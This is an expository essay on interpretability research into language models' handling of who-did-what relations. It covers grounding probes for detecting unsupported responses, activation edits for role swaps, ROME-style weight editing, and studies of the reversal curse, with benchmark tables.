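In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe to estimate, without extracting propositions, whether a response contains anything its source doesn't support. The probe reads the vectors of a second model, the observer, which takes the source, the question and the finished response as input and writes nothing. The method therefore works even if outsiders can't access the internals of the model that wrote the response.

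Rathmayr and colleagues average the observer's middle-layer vectors over the response's tokens into a single vector, h. They rescale h, reduce it to 512 principal components and fit a linear probe, whose score they convert into a probability. They train the probe on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries in which annotators marked unsupported passages, and test it on another 2,700.

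| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Grounding probes, four observers | 0.879–0.894 |
| The same four observers, asked directly | 0.418–0.728 |
| MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against sources | 0.663 |
| LettuceDetect-large, trained on RAGTruth to mark unsupported passages | 0.864 |
| Best probe averaged with LettuceDetect-large | 0.924 |

The gap between the first two rows is probably too large, because Rathmayr and colleagues used one untuned prompt for all the observers, and a score of 0.418 is worse than guessing. The probes were weakest on summaries, at 0.770 to 0.838, and their scores fell to between 0.643 and 0.704 on summaries from another dataset.

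Nobody appears to have measured these probes on role swaps alone, and the paper doesn't break its results down by type of error. The probes might fail on swaps because they are linear and can only add up separate clues. If the observer's vectors recorded the roles in the source and in the response only as separate pieces of information, correct and swapped responses would have the same average score, and AUROC on a balanced set of swaps would be exactly 0.5. A probe can detect swaps only if the observer has already compared the two sets of roles and its vectors represent the mismatch. Observers may well do this, but the overall AUROC doesn't show whether they do. Rathmayr and colleagues have released their probes, so anyone could run them on matched reversals.

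A probe for role swaps would need to be trained on natural examples as well as artificial ones. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the vectors of the model that wrote the response. The researchers inserted errors into some of the training examples, including wrong subjects and objects. Probes trained on these inserted errors did poorly on errors the model had made by itself.

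### A correct record or a misread source

Whether we can detect a swap from the writing model's own vectors depends on where the error arose. Suppose the source is "The author was saved by the lawyer", the model writes "The author saved the lawyer", and a perfect probe reads the model's record of the source.

| What went wrong | Record of the source | Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recorded the roles correctly but wrote the wrong claim | lawyer saved author | author saved lawyer | mismatch, so the detector raises an alarm |
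| The model misread the source | author saved lawyer | author saved lawyer | match, so the detector accepts the claim |

Reading the model's internal record can expose a false claim only when the record is correct. If the record contains the same mistake, even a perfect probe will reproduce it. Instructing a model to answer the opposite and training one to answer wrongly in Spanish both deliberately produced false claims alongside a correct record, so they are favourable tests for internal detection. The stereotypes are a more natural test, and there the record itself was sometimes wrong.

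It is uncertain how often natural role swaps are of the first kind. Dawlah and colleagues' results for Qwen3.6-27B suggest that many are, but their probe may have relied on information the model doesn't use, and it read roles only from short, isolated sentences.

An observer model can catch errors of the second kind because it reads the source for itself. It would be little help, though, if it misread the same roles as the writing model. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B usually names the patient as the agent in English passives. If it made the same mistake as an observer, it would tend to accept the swaps that a similar model makes.

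## Editing who did what

Suppose a model outputs that Alder acquired Birch (two invented companies), and an editor wants it to output that Birch acquired Alder. If the model read the claim only in its prompt, the claim exists only in its activations, the vectors it computes for that prompt, and an edit to them lasts only as long as the prompt. If the model learned the claim in training, it is in the weights, and an edit there affects every later prompt.

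### Relations the model has just read

Anyone who controls the prompt can change who did what by rewriting the sentence. Editing the activations is useful when the prompt has to stay as it is, and it also tests how the model represents roles. Several edits reliably change answers about facts in a prompt, but none of them swaps who acted and who was acted on.

| Edit | What it changes | Effect on "The lawyer saved the author" |
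|---|---|---|
| Exchange two binding vectors | which pair a word belongs to | none, since there is only one pair |
| Move along the order of introduction | which fact in a list the model retrieves | can fetch somebody from another sentence |
| Shift an entity or relation index | which cell in a grid of facts the model retrieves | can lead to another relation, if the text describes one |
| Add a constructed filler–role difference | who fills one role | replaces the lawyer or the author with somebody else |

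Exchanging binding vectors has the strongest results, reversing nearly every answer in Feng and Steinhardt's main test. Index shifts have weaker results but tolerate changes to the text. They still steered the answers after Dai and colleagues removed some of the second and third entities' attributes and relations from the stories.

The same constructed difference can work in many sentences. When Zhang and McCoy made the same change of subject in different sentences, the changes in ModernBERT's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. The change their formula predicts was even closer to the real ones, at 0.94.

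### The vector that would swap two roles

The earlier formula for exchanging two participants comes from comparing two tensor product representations. If A acts on B, the record contains

f_A ⊗ r_agent + f_B ⊗ r_patient

and after the swap it should contain

f_B ⊗ r_agent + f_A ⊗ r_patient

The verb's term is the same in both, so it cancels when we subtract the old record from the new one:

Δ = f_A ⊗ r_patient − f_A ⊗ r_agent + f_B ⊗ r_agent − f_B ⊗ r_patient

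Δ = (f_A − f_B) ⊗ (r_patient − r_agent)

The editor would multiply Δ by the fitted matrix W and add the result to the model's vector. In the earlier example with two numbers per vector, adding Δ changes the second column of the record from (−2, 1) to (2, −1), which makes the author the rescuer.

The formula implies that no single "swap the roles" direction works for every pair, so an editor has to build Δ separately for each one. Exchanging A and B changes the sign of Δ, so averaging the change over many randomly chosen pairs would give roughly zero. Feng and Steinhardt isolated their marks by averaging until the words cancelled out, but here the same method would cancel the signal.

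The editor also has to know the current roles. If the author is already the rescuer, adding the same Δ moves the second column to (6, −3). Unbinding the agent then gives (5, 0), which matches neither the lawyer (1, 2) nor the author (3, 1).

No published study appears to have added this vector to a language model. McCoy and colleagues came closest when they moved an adjective from the subject to the object. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) steers a related distinction in questions about where objects are. It compares a model's vectors for the same object when a question asks for its position and when the question uses it only as a point of reference. The steering changes the roles in the question but not the record of the scene.

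Its measure would suit a test of Δ. It subtracts the score of the role-reversed answer from the score of the right answer, then compares the effects of the role direction and a control direction on this margin. The test should also use both versions of the event and measure how the edit changes the gap between them, as Dawlah and colleagues do, so that an edit that only makes "lawyer" more likely doesn't count.

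### How locate-and-edit methods change a trained fact

Much of the work on editing facts a model learned in training uses locate-and-edit methods, which look for the place where the model retrieves a fact and then change the weights there. The best-known early example is ROME (Meng et al., 2022). It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and replaces the object. Later locate-and-edit methods include MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

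ROME locates facts by causal tracing. The researcher adds noise to the subject's vectors until the model loses the right answer, then restores internal vectors one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The results pointed to MLP layers at the subject's last token.

ROME then treats one of these layers as a lookup table. The layer's output matrix M turns a vector k, the key, into an output Mk, the value. The edit has three steps:

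1. Compute k at the subject's last token, averaged over several preceding texts.
2. Search for a value z* that makes the model produce the new object.
3. Change M so that k gives z*.

The new matrix is

M′ = M + (z* − Mk) k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Including C, which describes how keys vary in ordinary text, keeps the edit from affecting too many other prompts. Since k̂ᵀk = 1, M′k is exactly z*. Any other key q receives only the fraction k̂ᵀq of the change. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) calls this fraction the trigger strength.

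For example, if we leave out C and the key for "Birch" is (2, 0), then k̂ is (½, 0). A prompt that gives "Birch" a slightly different key, (1.8, 0.5), receives 90 percent of the change, and a prompt about Alder with the key (0.2, 2) receives 10 percent.

The edit therefore stores the new fact under its subject. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Birch" in "Birch acquired" can't reflect the verb, which comes later. Guo and colleagues explain that the subject's vector accumulates many attributes, and that the model selects the relevant one at the end of the prompt.

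### Editing "Alder acquired Birch" to "Birch acquired Alder"

ROME changes a fact's object and keeps its subject and relation, but reversing an acquisition changes the subject too. The closest available edit writes a new fact, (Birch, acquired, Alder), at the key for "Birch". The table lists predictions, not measurements, of what should happen if the model stores each fact under its subject.

| Prompt | Right answer after the edit | Key | Likely answer |
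|---|---|---|---|
| Birch acquired | Alder | Birch, edited | Alder |
| Alder was acquired by | Birch | Alder, not edited | not Birch |
| Alder acquired | not Birch | Alder, not edited | Birch |
| Birch was acquired by | not Alder | Birch, edited | Alder |

The model would then output that each company acquired the other. The last row is the hardest case, because the vector at "Birch" is identical in "Birch acquired" and "Birch was acquired by". Both prompts trigger the full edit, so the edit could even strengthen the claim that the editor wants to remove. The later layers would have to separate the two relations, but the search for z* mostly tests the edited wording and does little to ensure that they do.

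Writing a second fact, that Birch acquired Alder, under "Alder" has the same problem in reverse. The edit has to make "Birch" more likely after "Alder was acquired by" but not after "Alder acquired". These methods are designed to replace one name with another, whereas a role swap keeps the two names associated and changes only the relation between them.

### The reversal curse

Ordinary training also tends to store facts in one direction. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models couldn't complete "B is", a failure they called the reversal curse. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the right answer was no more likely than a random one.

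This is a retrieval failure rather than a role-swap error, but a careless fix could cause role-swap errors. From "Alder acquired Birch", a model should infer "Birch was acquired by Alder" but not "Birch acquired Alder", because a valid reversal inverts the relation as well as exchanging the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the shorthand "A is B, so B is A" hides this difference.

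Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the curse has two causes. One is inconsistency, in which a model represents an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it predicts the name, and may not treat the two representations as the same entity. The other is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs others with similar names.

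They derive the entanglement from the training rule. Suppose that two entities activate the MLP neurons with strengths α and β, and that g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss for each entity's vector. A training step of size η then changes the first entity's vector a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² g_a − η(α·β) g_b

The last term comes from the other entity. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so the other entity's gradient has half the weight of the entity's own.

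To test the argument, Wang and Sun trained small transformers on invented facts. They included both directions of every fact about one group of entities but only one direction of each fact about another group, then tested the models on the missing direction.

| Entities | Model | Result on the missing direction |
|---|---|---|
| One vector each, no names | standard | mean reciprocal rank 0.81 to 0.98 |
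| Two-token names | standard | 0.0% accuracy |
| Two-token names | predicts the entity's vector instead of its name | succeeds often, but less often with more layers |
| Two-token names | the same, with memory layers that keep entities apart | much better |
| Two-token names | standard, with memory layers | fails |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so 1 is a perfect score. The results in the first row show that transformers can in principle learn to reverse facts. Memory layers help only once the model predicts entities' vectors, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle and entanglement is another. When 20 entities shared each first or last name, the scores of the deeper models that predicted entities' vectors fell to near zero.

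This is good evidence about the small models, but it doesn't show that inconsistency causes the curse in large ones. The designers of the successful model also supply the missing link themselves, by specifying where the entity's vector is. Wang and Sun acknowledge this, and add that their memory layers are built on the assumption that every name belongs to a different entity, so synonyms would cause trouble.

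Wang and Sun also use "binding" to mean joining two internal versions of the same entity, whereas role assignment requires joining an entity to its part in an event. A model could recognise Alder correctly in both positions and still get wrong whether Alder was the buyer or was bought.

### Where reversal stands in 2026

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide part of a fact and train the model to fill it in. One method used BERT-style models, which read in both directions. The other used a left-to-right model and put a copy of the statement with some words hidden before the full statement. Next-word training gave nearly 0 percent accuracy on reversed facts.

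| Type of fact | BERT-style model | Left-to-right model with hidden words | Either, if training never hides the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The source is the entity named first in the original statement, and it is the answer to the reversed question. The last column shows that the models learned to reverse a fact only if training sometimes required them to give the source.

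Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that these models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. The model's vector for a fact was far from its vector for the reversed fact. A linear probe also couldn't reliably distinguish the difference between these two vectors from the difference between the vectors of unrelated facts (or, in the BERT-style models, of facts about the same source). The researchers therefore found no general direction in vector space for reversing a fact.

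The comparison of vectors is weaker evidence for separate entries than the last column of the table, which shows that training in one direction doesn't teach the model the other. The researchers took each vector at the point where the model supplies the missing name, so one comes from a question about A with the answer B, and the other from a question about B with the answer A. These vectors would differ even if the model retrieved both answers from a single record.

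In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got further with next-word training alone. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. The training data stated that Alice's husband is Bob and also included the sentences "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy at completing "The wife of Bob is" rose from about zero to about 50 percent.

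The simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" had no such effect, so the wording matters. The model also learned the shortcut of repeating the name after "wife of", answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the "names" were single-token numbers but only 10 percent for three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's view that reversal is harder when the model has to assemble an entity from several tokens, but longer names could also simply be harder to produce.

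These studies trained or edited only models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they don't show how often today's strongest models fail on reversed facts. Reversed facts may also be easier for models that can reason before answering.

### What a correct edit must pass

Editing studies usually check the edited prompt, paraphrases of it, and unrelated facts that should stay the same. An edit can pass all three and still leave the model with two companies that each own the other. Reversing "Alder acquired Birch" requires further checks:

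| Check | Example | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Alder was acquired by | Birch | the edit works only from "Birch" |
| Converse question | Who acquired Alder? | Birch | the new fact isn't available from the other side |
| Old claim | Did Alder acquire Birch? | no | the old fact survives |
| Consequence | Which is the parent company? | Birch | the edit changed a sentence but not what follows from it |
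| Other facts about both | Where is Alder based? | as before | the edit damaged the entity |
| Other acquisitions | Did Cedar acquire Dogwood? | yes, as before | the edit reversed the meaning of "acquired" |

The passive "Alder was acquired by" differs from the converse question "Who acquired Alder?" because the vector at "Alder" can reflect the verb only in the question, where the verb comes before the name.

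Some relations need different checks. Swapping the names in "Alder merged with Birch" doesn't change its meaning, so there is nothing to edit. If Birch bought several companies, "What did Birch acquire?" has several right answers, so a yes-or-no question is fairer. Xu and colleagues use them when a reversed relation has more than one answer.

### Edits tested in both directions

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called BAKE to test whether an edit also works in reverse. For example, after editing a model to complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England", they asked it for the capital of England. The table gives results for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters).

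| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Reverse question | Reverse yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 92.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 91.4% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | 98.6% | 89.8% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 93.5% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

ROME and AlphaEdit change the existing weights, WISE stores edits in an added memory, and IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt. IKE's advantage suggests that models can reverse a fact much more easily when it is in the prompt. When IKE failed, the model usually gave the original answer. Most of the other methods didn't make the right reverse answer more likely.

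The yes-or-no scores are probably too generous. The right answer after an edit is always "yes", so a method that makes the model agree more often scores higher. The question also names the edited subject, which can trigger the edit directly. For example, "Is the capital of England Paris?" contains "Paris", so the model doesn't have to retrieve "Paris" from "England".

Guo and colleagues tested editing on masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words and use attention in both directions. In these models, the first attention layer mixes information about the relation into the entity's vector, so the key depends on the relation's wording as well as the entity. The table gives accuracy on BAKE's reverse questions.

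| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, one version of the statement each | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, many versions of the statement | 63.2% | 83.6% |

Attention in both directions didn't make a forward edit work in reverse. In LLaDA-8B, the trigger strength for reverse questions was 0.08 after a forward edit and 0.56 after edits in both directions. The forward edit also raised scores on yes-or-no questions by 8 and 14 points without changing the results on reverse questions, which is another reason to distrust the yes-or-no format.

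Diffusion models might suit role swaps better than left-to-right models. In a diffusion model, "Birch acquired" and "Birch was acquired by" should give "Birch" different keys, so an editor could change one without changing the other. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested this. Their edits replace one participant with a new one, and no published benchmark appears to contain edits that swap the two participants.

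### Why an edit at one site may not hold

A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the fact. The best layer to edit is often not the one that tracing identifies. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model processes an entity in several steps before the answer is available. An edit can succeed at any step the answer depends on, wherever the fact is stored.

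For most facts, Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers that ended much later in the model than the main set. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the main set ended at layer 4.6 on average and the second at layer 13.9. An edit to the early layers could therefore seem to work while the second set still produces the old answer. It is unknown whether ordinary prompts ever use the second set, so an editor should test many wordings, not just the one that guided the edit.

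Editing activations has a similar problem, because models combine positional, lexical and reflexive signals when they retrieve a fact from a prompt. Suppose these signals have weights of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 (invented numbers). If an edit redirects only the positional signal, the new and old answers each score 2 and are equally likely. If it also redirects the lexical signal, the new answer scores 3.5 and the old one 0.5, which gives the new answer a probability of 95 percent under a softmax.

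The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues swapped these signals at the entities' own tokens, the positional and lexical signals mattered in layers 12 to 19 and the reflexive signal in layers 6 to 12. An edit at layer 15 would therefore be too late for the reflexive signal.

A test of the role-swap vector should therefore fit the formula separately at each token from the verb onward and add the matching vector at all of them. If a researcher adds a vector only at the full stop of "The lawyer saved the author.", the vectors at "saved" and "author" still come from the original event. The model can use them when it processes the question, so a failure in that case wouldn't refute the theory.
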